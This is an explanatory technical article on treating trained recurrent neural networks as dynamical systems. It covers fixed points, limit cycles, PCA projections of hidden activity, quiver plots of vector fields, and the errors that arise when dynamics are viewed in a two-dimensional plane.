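# Vector fields and limit cycles in trained recurrent networks, seen through principal components of hidden activity

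## What does it mean to treat a trained recurrent network as a dynamical system?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, one per unit, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier steps, so any memory, counting or timing must be reflected in how it changes. Engineers use these networks to forecast time series. Neuroscientists train them on the tasks they give animals and use them as models of brain circuits whose equations are unknown.

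A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how the state changes. A recurrent network is one because it applies the same rule at every step. We can therefore ask where its state comes to rest, which starting points lead there, and whether it ends up going round a closed path. With a hundred or more units, the state has too many dimensions to plot directly, so researchers usually find the two directions along which the recorded activity varies most, its first two principal components, and draw the movement as arrows in the plane they span.

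### The network equations

In its discrete form the network updates its hidden state $h$ by

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),$$

where $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$ and the trained weights determine the function $F$. In the simplest network, which Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, describe in their survey of neural architectures, $F$ is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

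$$h(t+1) = \sigma(W h(t) + W_{\text{in}} u(t) + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the connections among the hidden units, $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the connections from the input, $b$ is a constant offset for each unit, and $\sigma$ is a function such as tanh, applied to each unit separately. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced this design to give a network memory by feeding the hidden units' pattern of activity back to them. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, then trained it to predict the next symbol in strings from a small artificial grammar. The network received only the current symbol and its own previous hidden pattern, but it could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly.

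To treat a network as a dynamical system, we must define its state so that the state and the present input together determine the next state. In some architectures, the state includes more than one number per unit. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), for example, keeps a "cell state" alongside its hidden state. The hidden state and input alone don't determine the next hidden state, so they don't define a dynamical system without the cell state.

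Neuroscientists mostly start from a continuous-time equation, the rate network. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on up to fifteen cognitive tasks with the equation (leaving out its noise term)

$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \sigma(W h + W_{\text{in}} u + b).$$

The term $-h$ is a leak. Without anything to counter it, activity decays towards zero, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how fast. A computer cannot follow the equation continuously, so it takes short steps of length $\Delta t$ in the direction of the current derivative, a procedure that bears Euler's name. Writing $\gamma = \Delta t / \tau$, one step is

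$$h(t+1) = (1-\gamma)\,h(t) + \gamma\,\sigma(W h(t) + W_{\text{in}} u(t) + b).$$

Driscoll and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2, so each step keeps 80% of the old state and mixes in 20% of the new. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows that at $\gamma = 1$ the old-state term disappears, leaving the ordinary discrete network. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) includes both cases. Its networks all ran with a step of 20 ms and had time constants of 20, 40 or 200 ms. When the time constant is 20 ms, it equals the step, so the old-state term cancels completely and the "continuous-time" network is an ordinary discrete one.

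The step size cannot move a fixed point (a state that the network maps to itself), because $\gamma$ cancels when $h(t+1) = h(t)$ in the equation above, but it can change whether the state stays near one. For example, if a continuous system circles a fixed point at constant radius, moving 0.2 radians per step, an Euler step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle, at $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$ times the radius. The simulation therefore spirals outwards, and after one full turn, about 32 steps, the radius has grown by 87%. Training acts on the simulated map, so the analysis should use that map, with its own $\Delta t$. For a nonlinear network, calculations of this kind hold only near a fixed point, as *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) explains.

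Papers also define the state differently. Some put the squashing function inside the sum, so the state $x$ consists of unsquashed "activations" and the firing rates are $r = \tanh(x)$ or similar. When a unit is near its ceiling, $r$ barely changes even if $x$ changes a lot. The principal components of the activations can therefore differ from those of the firing rates in the same network.

### What training leaves open

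A trained network usually has a linear readout, $y = C h$, which turns the hidden state into an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that output and a target, but it doesn't specify how the hidden state should move to produce the output. Sussillo and Barak start from this observation in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They contrast trained networks with networks built around a known mechanism, such as John Hopfield's memory networks, where the designer chooses the resting states in advance.

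Many different mechanisms could produce the same output. The networks that Driscoll and colleagues drew had 256 units and three outputs, so the state could move in at least 253 independent directions without changing the output. The equations also rule out very little. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a theorem by Funahashi and Nakamura that continuous-time recurrent networks, given enough units, can approximate any finite stretch of any trajectory of any dynamical system.

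*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) uses the 1-bit flip-flop as its running example. In this task, a network receives occasional positive or negative pulses, and its output must match the sign of the latest one. The paper's solution has two resting states, one per sign, and a large enough pulse pushes the network from one to the other. But a network whose state circled forever on one of two separate loops could solve the task equally well, provided that the readout gave no weight to the circling. Both networks would score perfectly, so telling them apart requires examining their internal activity.

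A trained network's dynamics are much easier to examine than a brain's. Because the weights are known, a researcher can put the network in any state, including states it never visits during the task, and compute exactly which state comes next. With recorded neurons, researchers have to guess the rule that determines the next state, and often the inputs too. Versteeg and colleagues point out that a model with the wrong inputs can reproduce the activity perfectly and still get the dynamics wrong.

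### State space and what can happen in it

State space has one axis per hidden unit. A hidden state is a point in this space, and the path of that point over time is a trajectory. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state is two numbers, position and velocity. A swing back and forth traces a closed path in the plane of those numbers. An arrow at any point of the plane shows how the pendulum's state would change next, and the rule that assigns the arrows is the vector field.

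The pendulum has two fixed points, hanging still and standing exactly upright. In a discrete network, a fixed point satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, u)$; in a continuous one, the time derivative of the hidden state is zero there. Fixed points differ in how nearby states evolve. With a little friction, a pendulum nudged away from hanging still swings less and less and returns, which makes hanging still an attractor, a state to which nearby trajectories converge. If every small deviation grew, the point would be a repeller.

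The pendulum's upright position is a saddle, a point that the state approaches along some directions and leaves along others. Almost any nudge makes the pendulum fall, but from each position close to upright, one exact speed carries it up to the balance point and no further. Sussillo and Barak thought saddles with a single escape direction were especially useful to a network because they can gather trajectories from a large region and send them to two different attractors.

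Each attractor in a network has a basin of attraction. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) defines the basin of an attractor $A$ as the set of states $x$ for which the distance between $F^k(x)$ and $A$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, where $F^k$ means $k$ applications of the update. When a network has several attractors, the boundaries between their basins are the sets of states that converge to a saddle. In the flip-flop, a pulse changes the stored bit if it moves the state across the boundary, and a pulse too weak to do so leaves the bit unchanged.

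An attractor can be a ring of fixed points rather than a single point. Several of the networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained used an approximate ring of this kind to store a direction, such as where to look. The state returns to the ring if something pushes it off, but stays wherever it is along the ring. On a plot the ring looks like a loop, but the state does not travel around it.

A limit cycle is a loop that the state travels round. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual definition, a closed orbit that is isolated and is more than a single point. "Isolated" means that there are no other closed orbits right next to it. A frictionless pendulum also follows a closed path, but a slightly harder push puts it on a slightly larger closed path, where it stays, so none of its paths is a limit cycle. In a pendulum clock, friction drains energy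 and the escapement restores it in small kicks. If the clock starts with a swing a little too wide or too narrow, it returns to its usual swing. That path is an attracting limit cycle, and a network with one has a rhythm that it returns to after small disturbances.

Eisenmann and colleagues define an $m$-cycle in a discrete-time network as $m$ distinct states that the network visits in turn before returning to the first. A network that moves around a closed curve by one radian per step never returns exactly to an earlier state, because no whole number of steps adds up to a whole number of turns. People who study trained networks generally call that closed curve a limit cycle too.

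Recurrent networks shouldn't be expected to have limit cycles by default. *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity* (2026) cites a result by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers that activity in large networks with random weights either settles to a fixed point or becomes chaotic, depending on the parameters, and that stable periodic orbits do not arise on their own. This result applies in the limit of infinitely many units, so a random network of a hundred units could still have a limit cycle. Training doesn't always produce limit cycles either. Driscoll and colleagues found many kinds of fixed-point structure but no limit cycles in their fifteen-task networks, and suggested that tasks with specific timing demands might need limit cycles.

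### Every picture belongs to one input

All of these definitions assume that the input stays constant. If $u$ changes, so does the function $h \mapsto F(h, u)$, and its fixed points can move, appear or vanish. One set of weights therefore defines many dynamical systems, one for each constant input. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, using a constant input to select the frequency. They analysed it as 51 separate systems, and the fixed points they found for a given input did not exist without that input.

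Driscoll and colleagues treated the periods of a single trial in the same way. In one of their memory tasks, the network first receives a cue for the task, then receives a stimulus, holds it in memory, and responds. Inputs are constant within each period, apart from noise. The period before the stimulus and the memory period have identical inputs and therefore the same fixed points, but the network behaves differently in them because it enters them from different states. Before the stimulus it sits at a central fixed point, and afterwards it moves to the ring that stores the stimulus direction.

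Inputs that change continuously are harder to analyze. If they change slowly enough, the state can stay close to the fixed point for the current input, and neuroscientists often model responses to slow stimuli on that assumption. If they change quickly, the fixed points found by holding the input at any one value may have little bearing on the network's behavior, a limitation that Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge for tasks such as tracking a moving target. Brief pulses are easier to analyze. Sussillo and Barak left the pulses out when they looked for the fixed points of their flip-flop network, because they cared about where the state settles between pulses.

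### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds new axes for a cloud of points, in order of how much the points spread along them. Suppose that a network with $N$ units has run for $T$ steps, which gives $T$ hidden states. The procedure is:

1. Centre the activity. Compute the mean hidden state $\bar h$ and subtract it from every state.
2. Form the covariance matrix $S$, an $N \times N$ table. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the average, over all steps, of the centred activity of unit $i$ times that of unit $j$. The diagonal holds the variance of each unit.
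3. Take the eigenvectors of $S$, meaning the directions $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning: $S v = \lambda v$. Sort them by their eigenvalues $\lambda$, largest to smallest.
4. Project. The coordinate of a state along component $k$ is $v_k \cdot (h - \bar h)$.
5. Read off the explained variance. Component $k$ accounts for the fraction $\lambda_k / (\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N)$ of the total.

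The variance of the activity along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top S v$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix. Maximising this while keeping the length of $v$ at 1 gives $S v = \lambda v$, and the variance at the solution is $\lambda$. So the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance. Each subsequent eigenvector, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

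Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Three units follow

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ 0.2 \cos 2t).$$

Each unit's activity has mean zero over a full cycle, so it doesn't need centering. The averages of $\cos^2 t$ and $\sin^2 t$ are both 0.5, and the third unit has variance $0.2^2 \times 0.5 = 0.02$. The products of different units all average to zero, so the covariance matrix is diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02. The first two components therefore account for $1.00 / 1.02$, or 98%, of the total variance. On the PC plane the trajectory is a circle. In the full space it also rises and falls twice per turn, which the plot doesn't show.

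Because the first two eigenvalues are equal, PCA determines the plane but not the axes within it, and software returns a more or less arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions in that plane. The sign of a component is always arbitrary, so the same loop can turn clockwise in one analysis of the data and anticlockwise in another.

In the example, the circle appeared in the plane of the first two units. Real networks tend to spread such a circle over all their units in different proportions, and people use PCA because it recovers the circle just as well in that case. But PCA recovers only the shape of the cloud of states, so shuffling the states in time gives the same components. The three curves above could come from a network with a limit cycle or from one with no rhythm of its own whose input drives it round in a circle, and the explained variance would be 98% either way. A unit with little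 variance can still matter, since a readout with a weight of 5 on the third unit would turn its 2% into a full-sized output.

The principal components also depend on which hidden states are used to compute them. Driscoll and colleagues computed the first two from the memory period of a task and plotted activity from the other periods on the same axes. They also reported how much of the variance in each period those axes captured, since a plane that captures most of the variance in one period may capture little in another. For brain recordings, Vyas and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that the activity of a hundred neurons can often be reduced to ten or twenty dimensions with a loss of about 5% of the variance. Reducing it to two dimensions will usually lose much more.

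### Where the approach came from

PCA of hidden units and the dynamical view of networks were both in use by the early 1990s. In 1991 Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in simple English sentences, some with relative clauses. He used PCA because 70 dimensions can't be viewed directly and because the distinctions the network used need not line up with individual units. When he plotted sentences as trajectories, the second component marked whether the subject was singular or plural. For the sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart through the relative clause and came together after the main verb, when the distinction was no longer needed for prediction. The nesting of clauses showed up on the first and eleventh components, so the amount of variance a component explained was a poor guide to its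 grammatical relevance. Elman also warned that PCA is linear and may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear computation.

*Phase-Space Learning*, a 1994 conference paper by Tsung and Cottrell, proposed training networks by matching vector fields. (Its "phase space" is state space as defined above.) The usual way of training a network on a rhythm repeatedly resets it onto the desired path, so the network is only trained to go from a point on the path to a point near it. Tsung and Cottrell noticed that trained networks tended to move from nearby points back to the path, although the training did not require this stability. They offered some possible reasons, including that unstable rhythms may need more complicated equations. They then made the stability an explicit part of training by adding examples whose arrows point towards the path.

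Recurrent networks learned small systems well. With 1,500 training examples, one network learned the van der Pol oscillator, a textbook example of a limit cycle. Another learned four limit cycles, one in each quarter of the plane, and stayed on one until an outside push moved it to another. When a network was trained on two cycles, one inside the other, an unstable cycle that was not in the training set appeared between them. This cycle was visible because the networks carried only two numbers from step to step, so the whole vector field could be plotted without PCA.

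In 2013, Sussillo and Barak brought the two lines of work together for large trained networks, with a method that searches the full state space for fixed points and then displays them on principal components. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) credits the analysis of recurrent networks with many of the patterns that researchers later used on transformers. Neuroscientists now call the programme "computation through dynamics", the name Vyas and colleagues gave it. They hope that populations of neurons follow fairly simple rules even where single neurons are hard to interpret, and they use trained networks to generate hypotheses about those rules. Vyas and colleagues accept two- and three-dimensional plots as a way to get a sense of where the state is and how it moves, but for quantitative work they want enough dimensions to hold all or nearly all of the variance.

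## How is a vector field drawn over a grid of initial states, and what do its arrows show?

A quiver plot shows a vector field as arrows at the points of a grid. A pendulum's state has only two coordinates, so a grid point is enough to determine the arrow. In a network with 100 units, a point on the PC plane gives only two of the 100 coordinates needed to compute the update. The usual solution is to set the other 98 principal components to zero, which starts the network from a state exactly in the plane.

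### The procedure

1. Run the trained network on a set of task trials and record every hidden state.
2. Compute the mean $m$ of the recorded states and their first two principal components. Put the components side by side as the columns of an $N \times 2$ matrix $V$.
3. Lay a grid of points $z = (z_1, z_2)$ over the PC plane, say 20 by 20.
4. Lift each grid point to a full hidden state, $h = m + Vz$.
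5. Choose an input $u$ and apply the network once to each lifted state, which gives $F(h, u)$.
6. At each $z$, draw the arrow $a(z) = V^\top (F(h,u) - h)$.

The columns of $V$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $V^\top V$ is the identity and the lifted state has coordinates $z$. The next state has coordinates $V^\top(F(h,u) - m)$, and subtracting $z$ gives the formula in step 6. An arrow drawn at its true length therefore ends where the next state would appear on the plot.

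In a rate network, plotting the time derivative instead of the Euler step changes the arrows' lengths but not their directions. In an LSTM, the PCA and the lifting must include the cell state as well as the hidden state.

Plotting software often rescales arrows to keep them from overlapping, so their lengths no longer show the true distances. *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2021) uses arrows for direction and a background colour for speed.

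### Choosing the plane

Step 1 doesn't specify which trials and time steps to use. BrainPy's *Dynamical system analysis for RNN*, a tutorial for a brain-modelling library, pools all 2,200 hidden states from 100 trials of 22 steps each in a 64-unit network. Pooling gives the most weight to the activity that takes up the most time steps. If the network waits for a stimulus during most of each trial, the waiting states largely determine the plane.

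A plane fitted only to settled activity can also be a poor choice. *Nonlinear model reduction* (2020) compares simplified models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for unstable waves. Components fitted only to states on the limit cycle missed an important part of the space that the system crossed on its way to the cycle. People judge whether a loop attracts nearby states from the arrows beside it, so the PCA should include some trajectories that are still approaching the loop.

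The order of the components can also change during training. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained to remember a location on a track, in which the component related to movement speed changed rank as the network learned. Comparing vector fields from two stages of training is therefore safer when both are drawn on the same plane.

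Random planes are an easy control to run. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) fitted planes to the activity of a 64-unit network running without input, then measured how strongly the network's response to a later cue depended on its position in each plane. The paper's method scored 0.268, higher than all 1,000 random planes, and PCA scored 0.254. The paper attributes the small difference between its method and PCA to the task's simplicity, which probably left the network with so few active dimensions that different methods found nearly the same plane.

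The plane normally passes through the mean, but it can be moved to preserve a symmetry in the network's dynamics. In a tanh network with no constant offsets and no input, reversing the sign of every unit's activity reverses the sign of the next state. If a recording covers only one side of state space, its mean is away from zero, and a plane through that mean may not preserve this symmetry. *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing* (2025) therefore computes its components about zero.

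### Activations, noise and input

The simplest choice is to run PCA on the variable that the update rule takes as input. If the rule takes the activation $x$ but the components come from the firing rates $r = \tanh(x)$, each lifted point must be converted back to an activation. This fails for a lifted rate of 1.1, for example, because tanh never exceeds 1. If the rates are $\max(0, x)$, all negative activations give a rate of 0, so even a rate that the network produces may not determine the activation.

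Murray (2023), in *Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations*, applied PCA to the firing rates of a 100-unit network and avoided this problem because the network's time step equalled its time constant, so the current rates and input alone determined the next rates. Murray also switched off the network's internal noise for the analysis. Accuracy was 100% without the noise, compared with 96.3% on the training trials with it.

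In other networks, noise is part of the mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a process that jumps at random between a few hidden conditions, each with its own output probabilities. The networks received new random numbers as input at every step. Without this input, activity from random starting states settled to a single fixed point. When the input was on, activity followed closed orbits whose radius grew linearly with the input's variance.

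The average of that random input is zero, so a quiver plot drawn at the average input would show only movement toward the fixed point. It is better to apply the network to each grid state with many draws of the input and average the resulting arrows. This average can differ from the arrow at the average input because the network is nonlinear. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,u)$ outputs 0 at $u = 0$, but if $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, its average output is 0.5.

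When inputs carry task information, each input value needs its own plot. The BrainPy tutorial holds the input at equal evidence for the two choices when it searches for fixed points. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, plotted the input's contribution separately. They recorded neurons in rats that were judging whether more clicks came from the left or the right, and fitted a model with a two-dimensional state $z$. One plot showed the movement without a click, $F(z, 0)$, and another showed what a click added, $F(z,u) - F(z,0)$, weighted by how often clicks occurred at that state. Early in a decision, the clicks moved the state more than the internal dynamics did. Later the internal dynamics dominated, in a direction largely at right angles to the clicks' effect, a change that would have been harder to see in a single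 plot of the combined movement.

Trajectories drawn over a vector field may not follow its arrows if the two involve different inputs. In *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing*, the arrows show the internal dynamics of a model fitted to brain activity, whereas the trajectories also include external input. The difference between a trajectory and the arrows beneath it therefore shows what the input contributes.

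### How far should the grid extend?

The update rule gives an arrow for any state, including states the network could never reach. In a network whose last operation is tanh, every unit lies between $-1$ and 1 after the first step. A lifted state with a unit at 3 can only be a starting point, so its arrow doesn't show how the network behaves during the task.

Luo and colleagues drew arrows only in the region that at least 50 of 5,000 simulated one-second runs had visited. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* used a similar rule for its map of responses, leaving out grid cells with fewer than 50 trials. Its grid had 15 by 15 cells and covered 2.5 standard deviations either side of the centre.

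These rules count visits in the projection, where many different states can share the same point. A cell can therefore contain many recorded states that all lie far from the plane, while the lifted state at that cell is unlike those the network visited. Measuring the distance from each lifted state to the nearest recorded state in all $N$ dimensions would detect this.

Arrows outside the visited region can still be useful, for example to show where a strong push would send the network. The centre of a loop is often unvisited too, and the arrows there show whether nearby states spiral outwards. But training does little to directly constrain the dynamics in unvisited regions, so two networks that do the task equally well could have quite different arrows there.

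### Off-plane displacement

Let $d = F(h,u) - h$ be the whole movement from a lifted state. It splits into a part within the plane and a part perpendicular to it:

$$d = V V^\top d + (I - V V^\top)\, d.$$

The first part is the arrow. The second is the off-plane displacement, which the plot doesn't show. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up:

$$\|d\|^2 = \|V^\top d\|^2 + \|(I - VV^\top) d\|^2.$$

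A natural check is the hidden share of the movement,

$$s(z) = \frac{\|(I - VV^\top)\, d\|}{\|d\|}.$$

The ratio $s$ is 0 if the state stays in the plane and 1 if it leaves at a right angle. Computing it takes no further runs of the network, so every quiver plot could include it, for instance as a background colour. Where $s = 1$ and the arrow has zero length, the plot appears to show a fixed point, but the network has none there. Close to a true fixed point, both lengths are tiny and the ratio becomes unreliable, so it helps to report $\|d\|$ too.

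Take three tanh units without input. Units 1 and 2 drive each other through 1.2 times a rotation by 30 degrees, and unit 3 receives 0.5 times unit 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1' &= \tanh(1.039\,h_1 - 0.6\,h_2),\\
h_2' &= \tanh(0.6\,h_1 + 1.039\,h_2),\\
h_3' &= \tanh(0.5\,h_1).
\end{aligned}$$

Start from $(0.5, 0, 0)$. The sums inside the brackets are 0.520, 0.300 and 0.250, so the next state is $(0.477, 0.291, 0.245)$. The movement is $(-0.023, 0.291, 0.245)$, with length 0.381. In a plot of units 1 and 2, the arrow is $(-0.023, 0.291)$ and the movement of 0.245 in unit 3 is missing. The hidden share is $0.245/0.381$, or 64% of the movement's length. (It is 41% of the squared length, so a paper should state which it reports.)

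The share is this large partly because the loop the network settles on does not lie in the plane of units 1 and 2. The loop has a radius of about 0.77 in those two units. Unit 3 follows unit 1 one step late at about half the size, which puts the loop close to a tilted plane, $h_3 \approx 0.42\,h_1 + 0.24\,h_2$. PCA on the settled activity would find that plane. The state in it with the same first two coordinates is $(0.5, 0, 0.21)$, and its next state is the same as before because the next state does not depend on unit 3. Unit 3 then changes by only about 0.04, and the hidden share falls below 10%.

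A high explained variance doesn't guarantee a low hidden share, because explained variance depends on the states' positions, while the hidden share depends on how they move. The curve $(\cos t, \sin t, 0.2\cos 2t)$ from the section on principal components has 98% of its variance in the first two components. Its velocity is $(-\sin t, \cos t, -0.4 \sin 2t)$. The part in the plane always has length 1, and the hidden part reaches a length of 0.4, which is 37% of the full velocity's length at those moments.

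Even a small movement off the plane matters if it accumulates over many steps. After one step, the network is slightly off the plane, so the next arrow on the plot was computed from a different state than the one the network is in.

### Slices, averages and re-projected systems

The grid-and-lift procedure produces a slice, in which each arrow shows the true first movement from a state in one plane through the mean hidden state. People often mistake these arrows for one of two other things.

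An arrow at grid point $z$ can show the average movement of the recorded states that project near $z$, where each state's movement in the plane is $V^\top(h(t+1) - h(t))$. Computing this average doesn't require the network's weights, so neuroscientists can use it on recordings. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which tracks language models that repeatedly process their own output, averages the movements in each grid cell and leaves empty cells undefined. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* instead weights nearby movements by their distance from the grid point. This gives a smoother field, but arrows in areas with few observations then depend on movements recorded farther away.

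Averaging the movements at each state can hide how much they differ. *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks* computes both their mean and their variance, and uses the variance to measure the network's internally generated noise. In a noiseless network with constant input, a large variance within a small cell would suggest that states close together in the plane differ along a dimension outside it, and that this difference affects where they go.

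The other is a separate two-dimensional system. It starts at $z$, moves to $z + a(z)$, lifts that point back to a hidden state on the plane, and repeats. Each lift discards the off-plane displacement, so the network itself never evolves this way. Software that joins slice arrows into streamlines draws a smooth version of this re-projected system, so a closed streamline can appear even when the network has no limit cycle.

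A four-unit network makes the difference concrete. Let $x$ be a pair of units that we plot, $y$ a pair that we don't, and $R$ a rotation by 30 degrees:

$$x' = \tanh(1.2\,R x - 5\,R y), \qquad y' = \tanh(0.1\,R x).$$

The activity of $y$ is about a tenth the size of that of $x$, so it has only about 1% of the variance. But it feeds back strongly. For small activity, where $\tanh$ changes almost nothing, substituting the second equation into the first gives

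$$x(t+1) \approx 1.2\,R\,x(t) - 0.5\,R^2 x(t-1).$$

The solutions of this equation spiral to zero, shrinking by a factor of about 0.71 per step in the long run. From $x = (0.5, 0)$ and $y = 0$, the distance of $x$ from zero goes from 0.50 to 0.56, then to 0.41 and 0.20, and the network comes to rest.

On the slice at $y = 0$, by contrast, the update is $x' = \tanh(1.2\,R x)$, the same rule as for the first two units of the earlier example. Small states grow by 20% per step, and the re-projected system ends up circling at a radius of about 0.77, but only because $y$ is reset to zero before every step.

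Now suppose weak random input to $x$ keeps the full network moving. At a given $x$, the visited states have $y \approx 0.08\,x$ on average, so the average next value is $1.2\,Rx - 0.4\,Rx = 0.8\,Rx$. Near the centre of the same plot, states therefore move inwards in the average field but outwards in the slice.

PCA on this noisy activity would tilt the plane by slightly less than five degrees to include the typical $y$, which would be enough to turn the arrows in the slice inwards too. Fitting the components to different trials could give a different tilt. When weak directions feed back strongly, small errors in the plane can therefore reverse the conclusion, even when explained variance is high.

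Fluid dynamicists know this problem well because they build re-projected systems to save computing time. *Neural Closure Models for Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that such a model starts at the projection of the true state but quickly diverges from the projection of the full solution. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2019) warns that the discarded low-energy directions may matter to the dynamics and that removing them often leads to long-term instability.

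The safest method is to run the full network for many steps from each lifted state and project the trajectories only for display, so that the projection can't affect the dynamics. The plotted trajectories may cross, because different hidden states can project to the same point. The starting states all lie on the plane, so these runs can miss attractors whose basins don't intersect it.

Starting states can also come from perturbing the hidden state of a running network. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) does this with networks that navigate mazes and play video games, then plots the resulting trajectories on principal components. The trajectories generally returned to their original loop, though in two of the games they sometimes made long excursions first. The environment kept supplying observations during these runs, so the network and environment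 produce the loops together, and the loops wouldn't necessarily appear in a quiver plot drawn with a constant input.

### Two-unit networks

When a network has only two state variables, there is no off-plane displacement and every arrow shows the whole movement. Jordan and colleagues used this to study the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Without input, a GRU moves by

$$h(t+1) - h(t) = (1 - g) \odot \big[\tanh\!\big(U (r \odot h(t)) + b\big) - h(t)\big],$$

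where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. The update gate $g$ sets how much of the old state each unit keeps, and the reset gate $r$ scales the old state before the units mix. Both lie between 0 and 1 and normally depend on the state. Jordan and colleagues treated the right-hand side as a continuous-time derivative and mapped the vector fields that two units can produce.

In one series, they fixed both gates at one half and made $U$ three times a rotation by an angle $\alpha$. At 60 degrees, all trajectories in the portrait spiral into a fixed point at the origin. At about 47 degrees, that point becomes unstable and a limit cycle appears around it. As the angle falls further, the cycle gets larger and slower until new fixed points appear on it. There are then nine fixed points, four of them attracting. The most fixed points they found in any two-unit GRU was eleven.

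The cycle appears at an angle of about 48 degrees. The reset gate halves the factor of 3 to 1.5, so near the origin the state moves outwards when $1.5 \cos\alpha > 1$, which holds below that angle.

These portraits describe the continuous system, but a GRU normally moves the full length of the arrow at each step. At 60 degrees, the arrow from $(0.1, 0)$ is about $(-0.012, 0.065)$. It points slightly inwards, but it is long enough that its tip is 0.109 from the origin, further out than where it started. A GRU with these weights therefore moves away from the origin, even though the continuous portrait shows the origin as attracting.

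In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) tested whether a network can learn such a cycle. They trained a two-unit GRU on 667 time series from the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified model of a nerve cell that has a limit cycle. The network had to predict 29 steps from a single observation, with no further input, so it had to rely on its own dynamics. The trained network's vector field, like the target's, had an unstable fixed point with a limit cycle around it.

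### Low-rank networks

A larger network can also have an exact two-dimensional picture if its states never leave some plane. One way to arrange this is to restrict the rank of the connection matrix $W$, which is the number of independent directions in which the recurrent connections can push the state. Consider a rate network on activations, with constant input $I$ and time measured in units of $\tau$:

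$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + W \tanh(h) + I.$$

Let $W = \Gamma W_s$, where $\Gamma$ is $N \times 2$ and $W_s$ is $2 \times N$. Whatever the units do, $W\tanh(h)$ is a combination of the two columns of $\Gamma$. Split the input into $I = b + \Gamma I_s$ and consider the states $h = \Gamma y + b$, where $y$ is a pair of coordinates. Substituting gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\Gamma y - b + \Gamma W_s \tanh(\Gamma y + b) + b + \Gamma I_s.$$

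The two $b$ terms outside the tanh cancel, and every remaining term starts with $\Gamma$. The state therefore moves only within the plane, and its coordinates obey a closed equation:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + W_s \tanh(\Gamma y + b) + I_s.$$

This equation includes all $N$ units but depends only on the two numbers in $y$. On this plane, the slice, the re-projected system and the full network have the same dynamics. If the state starts outside the plane, the part $e$ perpendicular to it follows $de/dt = -e$ and shrinks to 37% of its size in each time constant, because the recurrent connections contribute nothing in that direction.

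Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, used this low-rank form to build networks with chosen dynamics. They fitted the right-hand side of the closed equation to a target vector field, and a 64-unit network reproduced a noisy van der Pol oscillator, including its limit cycle, within the plane. They point out that a network could match the target's movement in the projection and still move in directions the projection doesn't show. The low-rank form prevents this, provided the noise also acts only within the plane.

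A different constant input can change $b$ and so shift the plane parallel to itself. PCA on trials with several inputs may then need a third component, even though the dynamics for each input are two-dimensional. The derivation assumes that the state consists of activations. If the network applies tanh last, as in $h' = \tanh(Wh + b)$, the sums inside the tanh lie in a plane but the states lie on a curved surface, so a flat grid does not fit them exactly.

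Trained networks usually have full-rank connections, so the closed equation is at best an approximation. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied an intermediate case where the connections are a rank-one matrix plus random numbers. The rank-one part pushes activity along one direction, and a constant input adds a second. Their theory predicts that the response to an input lies on average in the plane of these two directions. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, PCA recovered that plane. The random connections added activity in all the other directions, and this activity grew quickly with the strength of those connections.

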